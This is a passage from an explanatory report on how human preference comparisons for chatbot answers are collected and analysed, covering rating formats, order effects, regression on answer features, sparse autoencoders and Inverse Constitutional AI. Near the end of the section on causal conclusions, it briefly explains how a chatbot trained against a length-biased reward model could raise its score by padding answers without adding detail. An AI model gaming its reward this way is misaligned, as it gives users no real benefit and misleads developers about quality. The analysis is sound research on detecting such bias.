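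### Sampling, mixing models and rewriting

The simplest way to get two answers to compare is to run one model twice on the same prompt. This suits developers who want to train that model, because the reward model will have to score answers of the same kind. But the two answers are often too similar for a comparison to show much about what raters prefer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) had each model answer every open-ended question 50 times, and many of the answers were similar or repetitive.

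Answers from different models vary more than answers from the same model, but they also differ in many ways at once. A model that uses more headings may also be more accurate, so if raters favour its answers, the headings will appear to help. Comparing answers from the same model would remove some of this confounding but leave less variation to study. The confounding is not a problem for a leaderboard, where the aim is to find out which model people prefer overall.

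In both cases the researchers observe differences they did not assign, so they can report that answers with headings win more often than similar answers without them, but not that adding headings would make an answer win. Movva and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own results, and point out that a reward model can learn a property that predicts choices even if it doesn't cause them.

To test whether a property affects preferences, researchers can take one answer, change only that property and ask raters to compare the two versions. Any consistent preference must then come from something the rewrite changed. However, the researchers have to name the property in advance, and the result applies only to their way of changing it. Sampled answers are therefore better for discovering factors that nobody has thought of, while rewritten answers are better for checking whether a suspected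 factor affects choices.

### How a second property changes with the first

Suppose researchers want to know whether raters prefer confident answers. A user asks whether to plant tomatoes outside in April, and the original answer has 24 words:

It's probably too early. Tomatoes don't survive frost, so in most places it's safer to wait until after the last frost, usually in May.

A researcher asks a model for a more confident version and gets this:

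> No. Tomatoes don't survive frost, so wait until May.

If raters choose the second version, they may like its confidence. But it is also 15 words shorter, and it replaces advice about frost dates with a single month. A more careful rewrite changes only a few words:

> Definitely not yet. Tomatoes don't survive frost, so in most places you have to wait until the last frost has passed, usually in May.

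This version also has 24 words and contains the same advice, so length can't explain a preference for it. Raters could still be responding to a difference in accuracy, since "definitely not yet" may be wrong for a gardener in a warm region even though "probably not yet" was reasonable. Rewording can't fully separate confidence from accuracy, because an expression of confidence is itself a claim that can be more or less justified.

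One way to separate the effects of confidence and correctness is to write a correct and an incorrect answer, each in a confident and a cautious version. Researchers can then estimate the effect of confidence separately for correct and incorrect answers. They should also count the words in each version and have someone who doesn't know the purpose of the rewrite list the differences, because a rewrite meant to change only confidence may change other things too.

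In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 25 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. For each post, they took the top-voted human reply and a reply from GPT-4o, and had a language model edit each reply in two ways. In one, the model looked for gaps and filled them. In the other, it followed suggestions from people with jobs such as teaching, coaching or human resources. In both cases, they told the model to make minimal edits and keep the original's voice and message.

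The human replies averaged 113 words. After the model filled the gaps, they averaged 317. When the model instead followed people's suggestions and had to stay close to the original length, they averaged 120. Asked which reply was best overall, raters chose the 317-word versions most often and the 120-word versions least often. The longer replies may well have contained better advice, but length and the type of edit changed together, so the ranking doesn't show that letting the model find the gaps works better than following people's suggestions.

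### Scores or choices

Scoring answers one at a time saves work when each prompt has several answers, since five answers need only five scores but ten judgements if every pair is compared. Scores also show whether the winning answer was good and how much better it was than the others.

Raters use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), where experts judged aesthetic quality, one expert's average score was 2.30 out of 5 and another's was 3.65. The share of each expert's scores that were either 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. Each expert's ranking had a correlation with the group's of between 0.78 and 0.92 when rankings were built from pairwise choices, and between 0.71 and 0.87 when they were built from scores. These experts were not judging chatbots, and the ranges overlap, but the results fit the usual argument that people find it easier to agree on an order than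 on a number.

Scoring answers individually and comparing them in pairs can also produce different winners. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), raters scored answers from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, on a scale of 1 to 7. In a separate task, they compared pairs of answers, with "equal" as an option. The researchers then converted the scores into choices by picking the higher-scoring answer in each pair, or a tie if the scores were equal. In 500 human comparisons, the converted scores and the direct choices disagreed 59.4% of the time. The paper's introduction gives 58%, but its results list that figure for the model judge, GPT-3.5.

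Only about 14% of the comparisons were reversals, in which one answer scored higher but the other won the direct comparison. In another 45%, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. Ties were more common with scores (41%) than with direct choices (31%), as one would expect when most answers get similar scores.

The disagreement also needs a baseline, because raters differ even when they do the same task. When Bansal and colleagues compared one rater's choices with the majority of three others, agreement was 62.7%, counting half a point wherever only one side had declared a tie. Under the same scoring rule, agreement between scores and choices is 63.1%. The comparison is rough because the two figures may pool raters differently, but it suggests that changing the question altered the results about as much as changing the rater did. It would therefore be wrong to attribute all of the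 59.4% disagreement to the choice between scores and comparisons.

Bansal and colleagues then tested whether an evaluation method favours systems tuned with the same method. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its pairwise choices, and used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers to a prompt. Human raters compared the picks with answers from an older OpenAI model. A random Alpaca answer won 33.9% of the time, a pick based on scores 39.2%, and a pick based on pairwise choices 45.1%.

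When human raters gave scores instead, the order switched. The picks based on scores beat the random answers by 5 points, and the picks based on choices beat them by 4.3. The earlier result showed a noticeable advantage for matching methods, but this 0.7-point gap could easily be chance, because a single win rate on the 553 prompts is uncertain by about 2 points.

A later NVIDIA dataset shows much closer agreement, though it doesn't repeat the experiment. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters scored both answers from 1 to 5, then said which was better and by how much. The difference in helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the strength of the preference. Raters chose right after scoring both answers, and the researchers averaged the three most similar judgements for each pair, both of which would make the results more consistent.

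Choices still added information, since the combined judgement favoured one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. Wang and colleagues also tested reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model has to identify the better answer. A reward model trained on helpfulness scores got 93.0%, and one trained on choices alone got 91.5%, or 92.7% when stronger preferences counted more heavily. Training the first model further on the weighted choices gave 93.7%. These differences are small, which suggests that the choice between the two formats matters less for training than Bansal and colleagues' results imply.

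### One verdict or several criteria

Asking raters for an overall verdict lets them decide how much accuracy, tone and detail should count. Asking about each criterion separately shows where an answer did well, but researchers then have to decide how to combine the results, and their weights may not match the raters'.

In their first study, Kumar and colleagues collected both ratings and rankings from 161 people whose jobs involve giving advice. Each person read two Reddit posts and four replies to each post: the top-voted comment, another highly rated comment, and replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. They scored every reply on six statements, such as whether it was clear, supportive or tailored to the person, and then ranked the four. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on almost every statement, but the two ranked about equally overall. Either the six statements left out something the raters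 valued, or they gave too much weight to small differences.

Asking about specific criteria first can also influence the overall verdict. The raters ranked the replies after considering whether each was effective, tailored and too eager to please, so they may have judged "best overall" differently from someone who simply reads four replies and picks one. Asking for the verdict first would avoid this, although the verdict might then affect the scores for each criterion.

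Separate criteria are most useful when the answers actually give raters something to judge, which HUMAINE's conversations rarely did for trust, ethics and safety.

### The wording of the question

Kumar and colleagues also used two different ranking questions. The first asked which reply was "the most effective overall". The second asked raters to "Imagine they follow this advice consistently over the next few months" and rank the replies by long-term benefit, considering feasibility, motivation and lasting effects on well-being or discipline.

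In the first study, GPT-4o moved ahead of GPT-5 on the long-term question, but the difference was not statistically significant. Replies from both models also increased their lead over the Reddit comments. The second study, which used the edited replies, produced a larger change at the top:

| Rank | Best overall | Long-term benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human reply, model fills gaps | GPT-4o reply, model fills gaps |
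| 2 | GPT-4o reply, model fills gaps | GPT-4o reply, model follows people's suggestions |
| 3 | GPT-4o reply, model follows people's suggestions | Human reply, model fills gaps |
| 4 | Human reply, model follows people's suggestions | Human reply, model follows people's suggestions |

A developer who trained on answers to the first question would therefore reward a different kind of reply from one who trained on answers to the second. The evidence is thin, with only 49 raters who each ranked replies to two posts. The long-term question also came second and named specific considerations, which may explain the change in rankings better than the longer time frame does. Raters were also predicting benefits, since nobody in the study followed the advice.

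Instructions can also reveal which answer researchers hope for. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied how chatbots should use what they remember about a user. Its instructions asked participants which answer they would prefer to receive, without suggesting that a more personal answer was better. With that suggestion, participants might have chosen personal answers just to follow the instructions.

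Naming criteria in the instructions has a similar effect. Bansal and colleagues told raters to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness along with their own judgement, so the raters' choices are weaker evidence of how much people care about harmlessness when nobody mentions it.

### Ties and strength of preference

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers. Thirty prefer A, ten prefer B, and sixty have no preference. If raters can choose a tie and researchers leave the ties out, A wins 75% of the remaining comparisons. If every rater has to pick an answer and those with no preference pick at random, A wins about 60%. The raters' opinions are the same in both cases, but the fitted difference in Bradley–Terry scores is about 1.1 in the first and 0.4 in the second.

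Wang and colleagues removed the option of a tie to make raters look harder for small differences. Raters could reject both answers as invalid, but otherwise had to say that one was at least slightly better. Forcing a choice can reveal a real but weak preference if many people judge the same pair. With three to five raters per pair, it also produced many weak or conflicting choices. The combined preference was zero for 22% of the pairs, and the researchers left those pairs out of training.

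When ties are allowed, some raters use them much more than others. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, individual experts' tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and those who declared more ties tended to agree less with the group. A high tie rate may therefore reflect raters' habits as well as similarity between the answers.

Asking how much better an answer is can help separate firm choices from doubtful ones. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* offered five options, from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Ten participants judged some pairs again three days later. They favoured the same side in 73.9% of the cases they had first marked "much better" and 58.6% of those marked "slightly better". There were only 75 repeated judgements, so the gap could be due to chance, but the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" choices. That makes the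 test less noisy, but it leaves out the close decisions, where small differences between answers would matter most.

### The order of the answers

People may favour an answer because of where it appears. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) compared choices before and after August 2009, when Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, stopped listing answers with equal scores from oldest to newest and began listing them in random order. An older answer was up to 30% more likely to be chosen when it was listed first than when the order was random, and the advantage of the first position grew with the number of answers on the page. These answers were written by people, not language models. The effect may also be smaller for paid raters who have to compare two answers, because Stack Exchange readers could stop after the first.

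In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested whether the order of two model answers affects which one raters prefer. They counted how often raters chose the same position when the answers swapped places. Someone choosing at random would pick whichever answer came first both times in 25% of pairs. For human raters, the rate was 20% for the position with the stronger bias.

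To detect an order effect, researchers need to show raters each pair in both orders and compare how often they choose the first position twice with how often they choose the second position twice. The first count alone isn't enough, because raters can also choose the first position twice through random mistakes. A rater who picks the better answer 72% of the time in either order, and otherwise makes random mistakes, would choose the first position twice in 0.72 × 0.28, or about 20%, of pairs, and the second position twice equally often.

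In the data from Wang and colleagues, the second answer won 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%. The second answer may have been fresher in the raters' memory. But the researchers could not rule out that stronger models had written more of the second answers, and helpfulness scores favoured the second answer by a similar amount.

Placing the answers in random order prevents this confusion, because no model gets the better position more often. Position still affects individual judgements, though. Suppose it alone decides one choice in five. Random order splits those choices about evenly between the two models, so a true win rate of 70% will appear as about 66%. Showing some pairs in both orders lets researchers estimate the size of the effect.

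Other information on the screen may also influence raters. Koo and colleagues falsely told raters that 85% of people preferred one of the answers. Raters followed the invented majority in 47% of cases, which the researchers compared with a chance level of 25%. Chance would be 50% for a single choice between two answers, so the result is hard to interpret without knowing how they counted the choices. Hiding other people's votes removes this possible influence.

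### Conversations, time and outside sources

Raters can quickly compare two answers to a single question, and both answers respond to the same text. But this comparison can't show whether a model remembers what the user said earlier or recovers from a mistake. Longer conversations can show this, though each turn depends on earlier ones. In PRISM, participants continued only with the model they had scored highest, so they compared different models only in the first turn. HUMAINE kept both models throughout, but a follow-up question prompted by one model's answer may make less sense after the other's.

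Results also depend on when raters judge the answers. In Bai and colleagues' data, Movva and colleagues found that answers offering direct advice won about 7 percentage points more often than answers that asked a clarifying question. Raters judged each answer before the conversation continued, so they could see that a question delayed help but not whether it led to better help later. A rating at the end of the conversation would capture any later benefit, but researchers would find it harder to tell which turn produced it.

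Raters also need enough time to read. Kumar and colleagues excluded anyone who spent less than 15 seconds on more than half of the rating screens. In the first study, a typical participant took about 21 minutes to read two posts and eight replies, give 48 scores, write eight suggestions and complete four rankings. A minimum time excludes people who click without reading, but it doesn't ensure that the rest read closely. Under time pressure, raters may rely more on features visible at a glance, such as headings and length.

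Whether raters may use outside sources should depend on what the study is for. Kumar and colleagues disabled copying and pasting and told raters not to use other tools, mainly to stop them from asking a chatbot to do the task. These rules matter little when raters are judging personal advice, but when they are judging factual answers, the rules also prevent them from checking a date or following a link. Such a study can show which answer people prefer on first reading. To find out whether people still prefer it after checking the facts, researchers would need to let some raters look things up.

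## Turning choices into a list of factors

After raters choose between answers, researchers can estimate how much each property of an answer changes its chance of being chosen. They can name the properties in advance or use a program to find differences that recur across many pairs of answers.

### Factors named in advance

The usual method is logistic regression, which adds a term for each factor to the Bradley–Terry formula. With length as the only factor, the formula becomes:

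P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB + β(xA − xB))))

As before, sA and sB are the strengths of the models that wrote the answers. The new term contains the difference in length, xA − xB, and a coefficient β for how much that difference matters. Researchers usually measure the difference in standard deviations, which reflect how widely the differences in a dataset vary. They fit β and the strengths together.

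Suppose A's model is stronger by 0.1, β is 0.5, and one standard deviation is 100 words. If the two answers are equally long, the terms add up to 0.1 and A should win about 52% of the time. If A's answer is 100 words longer, they add up to 0.6 and A should win about 65% of the time.

The extra 100 words multiply A's odds of winning by exp(0.5), or about 1.65, whatever the other terms are, but the effect on the win rate depends on those terms. If A's model were stronger by 2, the same 100 words would raise A's chance of winning only from 88% to 92%.

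Other factors go into the formula in the same way, each with its own difference and coefficient. Researchers can count words or headings with a short program. For a property such as politeness, they usually ask a language model which answer has more of it, and record 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for neither. Sharma and colleagues used this kind of regression to analyze 23 features.

Including the models' strengths changes what the length coefficient, β, means. If one model writes longer and more accurate answers than the others, its strength score accounts for that advantage, and β depends on how models do when their answers are longer than usual for them. Movva and colleagues leave the strengths out of their regressions, so traits common in a good model's answers can be mistaken for the reasons it wins.

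### What the shared prompt removes

Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, and the same rater judges both. Anything that would help or hurt both answers equally therefore drops out. Suppose that raters scored answers one at a time, and that coding questions led to long answers and generous scores. Length would appear to earn points even if no rater cared about it. If q is the bonus for a coding question, the difference between two answers to that question is:

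(q + βxA) − (q + βxB) = β(xA − xB)

The bonus cancels, and so does a rater's general generosity.

Properties that differ between the two answers do not cancel, so leaving one out of a regression can distort the estimated effect of another. Imagine 1,000 pairs judged by raters who care only about detail and choose the more detailed answer 70% of the time. In 900 of the pairs, the longer answer is also the more detailed one. The longer answer then wins 66% of all comparisons, and a regression with length as its only factor would indicate a clear preference for length. Adding detail as a second factor brings the length coefficient down to about zero. The regression can separate the two factors only because the shorter answer is more detailed in the other 100 pairs.

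It also works only if researchers measure detail accurately. Suppose a language model judges which answer is more detailed and gets a random 15% of the pairs wrong. With each factor recorded as 1 or −1, the same choices now produce coefficients of about 0.50 for length and 0.31 for detail, instead of the correct values of 0 and 0.85. When the language model says that the shorter answer is more detailed, it is wrong in 135 cases out of 220, because pairs in which the shorter answer really is more detailed are rare. The word count contains no errors, so it helps predict the choices in those cases, and length gets a larger coefficient than detail, the only property raters care about.

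A shared prompt also does not help when a factor matters more to some raters than to others. An ordinary coefficient averages across raters, so it may hide opposite tastes. Movva and colleagues therefore fitted a version of the regression in which each rater in Community Alignment has their own coefficient. They assumed the coefficients follow a bell curve and estimated its centre and spread. For answers written in paragraphs instead of lists, the centre was −0.37 and the spread was 0.42, the widest of any property they examined. The average rater preferred lists, but the curve implies that about 18% of raters preferred paragraphs.

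### DecipherPref

*DecipherPref* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2023), an early study of named factors, analysed 5,000 of the Reddit summary comparisons released by Stiennon and colleagues. Its list of factors included length, fluency, invented facts and how much of the post a summary covered. Simple programs measured length and coverage. GPT-4 judged each summary's fluency, split the summary into single facts and checked each fact against the post.

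Hu and colleagues ranked the factors by comparing them in pairs instead of fitting a regression. Each factor found only in the preferred summary counted as beating each factor found only in the other, so three such factors in one summary and two in the other would produce six results. They then used a Bradley–Terry model to estimate each factor's strength from these results. Serving the same purpose as the post, such as asking for advice, ranked first. Containing many invented facts ranked last, although containing none ranked only seventh.

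The researchers acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. A factor scores a win whenever it appears in a preferred summary, even if the rater never noticed it. For example, short summaries also tended to cover little of the post, so when raters rejected a summary for one of these properties, the other often received a loss too. As a check, Hu and colleagues added meaningless random factors, which did not end up among the strongest or weakest. But random factors are not correlated with other factors, so the check does not address this overlap. GPT-4 also made mistakes. In a sample of 50 summaries, it was right about 89% of the time when detecting invented facts and 83% of the time when judging whether a fact was relevant to the post.

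Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024) later used a simpler score with the same weakness in *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment*. They counted how often the preferred answer had more of a factor, subtracted how often it had less, and divided by the number of pairs, which gives a score between −1 and 1. For Reddit summaries, the score was about 0.60 for serving the same purpose as the post and −0.17 for using words that were not in the post. They scored each of the 13 factors separately, so two factors that usually occur together will both score well even if raters care about only one.

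### Finding factors with a sparse autoencoder

Researchers who name the factors in advance can only test what they already suspect. In Community Alignment, irrelevant remarks about sustainability made raters less likely to choose an answer, an effect few researchers would have thought to check for. Movva and colleagues designed their method to find such factors without being given a list in advance.

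An embedding model first turns each answer into 1,536 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Subtracting answer B's numbers from answer A's gives 1,536 new numbers that represent how the answers differ. People can't interpret these numbers directly, because a difference in tone, for example, is usually spread over many of them.

A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network with two parts, converts the 1,536 differences into something easier to read. The encoder turns them into 32 numbers, called features, and the decoder reconstructs the differences from these features. Training makes the reconstruction as accurate as possible while allowing only about 4 of the 32 features to be active (nonzero) for an average pair. With so few available, the network reconstructs the differences best if each feature stands for something that recurs in many pairs, such as one answer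 using a list and the other using paragraphs. A positive value means that answer A has more of the property, and a negative value means that answer B does.

Researchers choose the number of features, which affects how fine the distinctions are. When Movva and colleagues trained the network with 32 features on the Community Alignment dataset, they found 24 that were distinct and that they could describe reliably. When they trained it with 128, they found 72. A larger share of the 128 were redundant, and across all the datasets the extra features did not improve predictions of raters' choices.

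The next step is to put each feature into words. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which the feature has a very high value and describes how the answers differ. It does this five times with different pairs, producing five candidate descriptions.

To test a description, a smaller model labels each of 300 other pairs by whether the description fits A better, B better or neither. Movva and colleagues calculate the correlation between these labels and the feature's values, keep whichever of the five descriptions has the strongest correlation, and discard the feature if that correlation isn't statistically significant. With 32 features, one or two worthless descriptions would pass an ordinary 5% significance test, so they divide the 5% threshold by the number of features.

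This test is still fairly easy to pass. With 300 pairs, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough, and the average across features was 0.33. A description can therefore pass while fitting its feature only loosely, and Movva and colleagues advise researchers to read the underlying examples before relying on one. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed, compared with only 4.9 when they replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, an older way of summarizing many numbers with a few.

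Movva and colleagues also repeated the procedure on Anthropic's comparisons with a different embedding model and found similar features. Most of the matches they list are close, but some are not. For example, the nearest match for a feature about withholding instructions for a harmful or rude act was one about brief answers without specific details. A developer looking for safety problems would treat the two features differently.

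### From features to expressed preferences

The features show which preferences a dataset can measure. To find the expressed preferences, Movva and colleagues bring in the raters' choices and fit a regression for each feature:

P(A is chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + βz + γℓ)))

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α allows for any overall tendency to choose A. A feature becomes a factor if its coefficient β is clearly different from zero. In the Chatbot Arena data, 22 of the 32 features had reliable descriptions, and 7 of those 22 predicted raters' choices.

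The coefficients can look small even when the effect on the win rate is large. For sustainability in Community Alignment, the average coefficient across raters was −0.28, which multiplies the odds of winning by 0.76 for each standard deviation, yet the feature lowered the win rate by 34 points. This is because the feature is active in only 13% of pairs and its value is zero in all the others, so one standard deviation is much less than the difference between an answer that discusses sustainability and one that doesn't. The 34 points come from comparing pairs in which A has more of the feature with pairs in which B does. When two answers are equally long and only one emphasizes sustainability, that answer wins about 33% of the time and the other about 67%.

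Each regression includes only one feature and length, so it doesn't separate the effects of features that tend to occur together. If answers with headings also tend to be more direct, the coefficient for headings will include some of the effect of directness.

Holding length constant is optional, as Movva and colleagues point out, and whether to do it depends on the question. Detailed answers need more words, so comparing only answers of equal length may remove part of the reason people like detail. That comparison is useful to a developer who has already fixed the length of a chatbot's answers. A developer who wants to know whether people prefer detailed answers in practice should leave length out of the regression, though some of the effect may then come from length itself.

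The method is also poorly suited to studying accuracy. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, because correctness might dominate the choices and embeddings probably don't capture it. A correct answer and one with a single wrong figure can have almost identical embeddings.

### How well the discovered factors predict choices

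If the features capture what matters to raters, they should predict which of two answers, A or B, wins. Movva and colleagues measured how well they do this with the AUC, or area under the curve. The AUC is the chance that a model gives A a higher probability of winning in a randomly chosen comparison that A won than in a randomly chosen one that B won. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect predictions give 1.

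No model can reach an AUC of 1 on this kind of data, because some choices are close to arbitrary. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, for example, reports that preference prediction "hits a wall at 66%". Movva and colleagues therefore used a reward model as a practical upper limit. Across five datasets, a regression on the 32 features had an average AUC of 0.672, and the reward model had 0.766.

| Dataset | 32 features | Reward model | Share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
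|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit votes on comments | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| Anthropic's comparisons | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

Results vary widely around the average. On Arena, a short list of factors predicts choices almost as well as a reward model does. On Anthropic's comparisons, the features miss most of what the reward model uses. One possible reason is that Anthropic's comparisons include both dangerous and harmless requests, but the regression gives each feature the same weight for every prompt. A reward model can score a refusal higher when the request is dangerous and lower when it is harmless.

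Movva and colleagues also compared the features with reasons that raters had written for some of their choices in Community Alignment. The program had not used these explanations. For 5,000 pairs, a language model judged whether the explanation mentioned any of the features active in that pair. It found a match for 60.4% of the explanations, compared with 33.3% when the researchers substituted random inactive features. One rater, for example, wrote that a list made a planned route easier to understand, and the strongest feature for that pair was the use of a list. In another case, the rater praised a plot outline for its structure, but the strongest feature concerned time management.

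This is good evidence that the features describe differences people notice, but weaker evidence about what people prefer, because the judge was told to ignore direction. If a rater praised an answer for discussing AI, a feature described as "does not discuss AI" would count as a match. The 33.3% match rate for random features also shows that general descriptions match many explanations by chance.

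### Asking a language model for the reasons

Another way to discover factors is to show a language model the two answers and the rater's choice, and ask it to explain the choice. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, used this approach to run Anthropic's Constitutional AI backwards. Constitutional AI starts with written principles and has a model judge answers by them. The inverse method starts with the judgements and looks for a short list of principles that would reproduce them. It has five steps:

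1. A language model reads each pair and the rater's choice, then proposes principles that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups principles with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one principle at random from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the comparisons and says whether it favours the first answer, favours the second or is irrelevant.
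5. The program drops principles that apply to less than 10% of the comparisons or are wrong more often than right. It ranks the others by the number of choices they get right minus the number they get wrong, and keeps the top few.

A language model then judges pairs with only this list as guidance, and the researchers check how often it agrees with the original raters.

Agreement with human raters can be a misleading test of a list of principles, because language models already have many of the same preferences as the raters. Findeis and colleagues tested their method on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions for which four people had judged each pair of answers. GPT-4o's choices closely matched the majority's even without any principles, and adding the principles did not help, so an empty principle such as "choose the better answer" might have done equally well.

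The researchers therefore reversed every choice, so that the worse answer counted as the preferred one. Without principles, GPT-4o's judgments matched only 27% of the reversed choices. With principles drawn from 65 reversed comparisons, they matched 66% of the choices in a separate set of 65. GPT-4o could not have reached 66% from its default preferences, so the principles must have contained information about the choices. The older GPT-3.5 did no better than chance with the same principles, so a low score can also reflect a judge model's inability to follow instructions.

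Findeis and colleagues also tried to explain why participants from one region in PRISM had ranked Mistral 7B higher than others did. The principles suggested that this group liked concise answers. But the analysis used only 30 pairs, with none held back for testing, and Mistral 7B had won all of them. Any consistent feature of Mistral 7B's answers would have looked like a preference of the group, so the result is best treated as a hypothesis to test on other models' answers.

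Movva and colleagues compared the two approaches by taking the top ten factors from each on five datasets. With length held constant, 43 of the autoencoder's 50 factors had a statistically significant relationship with raters' choices, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. Inverse Constitutional AI tended to produce general principles, such as creativity and clarity, and missed Arena voters' preferences about formatting and unsafe requests. It did better on a safety dataset, where eight of its factors remained significant when all 20 were in one regression, compared with four of the autoencoder's. Movva and colleagues were evaluating their own method, but the safety result suggests that the two methods can find different factors.

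### The 21 categories of the "canonical basis" study

Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, also asked a language model for reasons, but counted them instead of testing how well they predicted choices. They took 18,319 single-turn English comparisons with a clear winner from Chatbot Arena. For each one, GPT-4o suggested why the rater had preferred the winning answer, which produced 4,469 different reasons overall. GPT-4o then sorted these into 230 categories, and the researchers kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of comparisons.

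The most common categories of reasons GPT-4o gave were clarity (48% of comparisons), thoroughness (39%), accuracy (29%) and conciseness (15%). A comparison could have several reasons.

The 21 categories cover more than 89% of the 4,469 reasons. The paper's abstract states that they capture more than 89% of "preference variation across individuals", which is a different claim, because the categories could cover nearly all the reasons and still predict few of the choices.

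The percentages for individual categories need similar care. The figure for clarity, for example, counts the comparisons in which clarity seemed to explain a win but not those in which the clearer answer lost, whereas a regression uses both. GPT-4o would also have given a reason for a choice that a rater had made at random.

To check GPT-4o's reasons, Vodrahalli and colleagues showed 50 Prolific workers 20 comparisons each and told them which answer had won. The workers selected likely reasons from a list containing GPT-4o's reason, several from other comparisons, and "other". They selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other" only 8.35% of the time. Because "other" was selected so rarely, the researchers conclude that their categories cover over 90% of real preferences. But the workers had not made the original choices, so they were judging which reasons sounded plausible,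 and a reason like "clarity" sounds plausible for almost any winning answer.

The categories are more convincing as a way to describe models. When Vodrahalli and colleagues ranked models using only the comparisons assigned to conciseness, GPT-3.5 came first, GPT-4 (first overall) came third, and PaLM 2 (sixth overall) came fourteenth.

### Which conclusions need an experiment

The studies described here all look for associations in choices that raters have already made. Researchers can use these associations to find out which kinds of answer win in a dataset, whether raters in two datasets prefer opposite things, and which comparisons deserve a closer look. To claim that a factor caused the choices, they need an experiment with rewritten answers.

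Such an experiment could help explain the negative coefficient for sustainability, which the regression would give whether raters disliked advice about sustainability or only objected to it when it was irrelevant. Researchers could take an answer about formal clothes, add a sentence about renting an outfit to reduce waste, and ask raters to compare the two versions. They could then make a similar change to an answer for someone who had asked for environmentally friendly clothes. If the addition lost votes only in the first case, raters would be objecting to irrelevance, but if it lost votes in both, they might dislike the advice itself.

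Several explanations can fit the same choices equally well, so more data of the same kind would not replace the experiment. Findeis and colleagues say that with their method, different lists of principles may reproduce the choices with similar accuracy. They warn that someone could pick whichever explanation supports a prejudice about a demographic group.

A reward model can still learn a factor that doesn't cause choices, because its training rewards only correct predictions. In the example with 1,000 pairs, raters wanted only detail, but length received the larger coefficient because the measure of detail contained errors. A reward model that recognizes detail imperfectly could learn the same weights. It would predict the choices in those pairs well, since longer answers usually contained more detail.

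The problem appears when developers use the reward model in RLHF. The chatbot can raise its score by adding words without adding detail, which breaks the link between length and detail that the predictions relied on. Raters in the example would gain nothing from the padding. Developers can check for this before training the chatbot by padding some answers and seeing whether the reward model scores them higher. If it does, the reward model favours length, but developers would still have to show raters both versions to find out whether people do too.

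## What raters reward in length, formatting, tone and refusals

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* estimates how twelve features of an answer relate to its score in PRISM. The analysis covers the first turn of 7,978 conversations, in which 1,396 participants scored 29,347 answers from 21 models. Within a conversation, the highest and lowest scores were typically 52 points apart.

Programs measured the features from the text alone. Seven were meant to match qualities that PRISM's opening survey had asked about. For example, the programs represented helpfulness by how similar in meaning an answer was to the prompt, and safety by the number of warnings and caveats. The other five, which the survey had not asked about, were length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, phrases that praise or validate the user, and phrases that models use to refuse or to point out that they are an AI.

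The regression includes all twelve features at once:

score = c + m + p + β₁x₁ + … + β₁₂x₁₂ + error

The constant c removes whatever the answers in a conversation share, while m and p adjust for the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position on the screen. Each x is a feature measured in standard deviations, so each β is the difference in points associated with being one standard deviation higher on that feature than the other answers to the prompt.

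| Feature | Points per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence (not cut off, no repetition) | +1.58 |
| Warnings and caveats | +0.05 |
| Refusal or "as an AI" language | −2.14 |

Length has the largest weight of the twelve features, but together they explain only a modest part of the scores. The model and the position accounted for 19.5% of the variation within conversations, and adding the features raised this to 25.6%.

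### Why longer answers scored higher in PRISM

PRISM's 50-word limit kept the answers short, with a median of 57 words. The regression uses the logarithm of the word count, so going from 30 words to 60 counts as much as going from 60 to 120. The result is therefore mostly evidence about whether a few sentences are enough, and provides little evidence about whether people would rather read 600 words than 300. In written feedback, 24% of participants asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers, while 7% asked for shorter ones.

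Movva and colleagues also found that PRISM participants disliked minimal answers. With length held equal, giving an informative answer of several sentences instead of a refusal or a brief acknowledgement raised the win rate by 44 points, and answering only "yes" lowered it by 32.

In later turns, participants scored two answers from the same model, and the length effect fell from 5.56 points to 1.84. The effect of relevance fell to 1.12 and the penalty for refusal language to 0.81. The first-turn regression already adjusts for each model's average score, so a tendency for better models to write longer answers doesn't fully explain the drop. Another possible reason is that a model may do badly on one kind of prompt, for example by evading questions about religion, and two answers from that model will often share the fault. Participants had also chosen to continue with this model, which may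 have left less variation in quality to reward. The first-turn weights correctly predicted which of the two answers would score higher in 54.8% of 17,908 pairs, not far above chance.

The effect of length also depended on the prompt. It grew by 1.38 points for each standard deviation of prompt length. It was 1.68 points larger when participants discussed a controversial subject, and 0.96 points larger when they discussed their values, than when they chose any subject they liked. Covering several sides of a controversy takes more words, so part of the increase for controversial subjects probably comes from what the longer answers contained.

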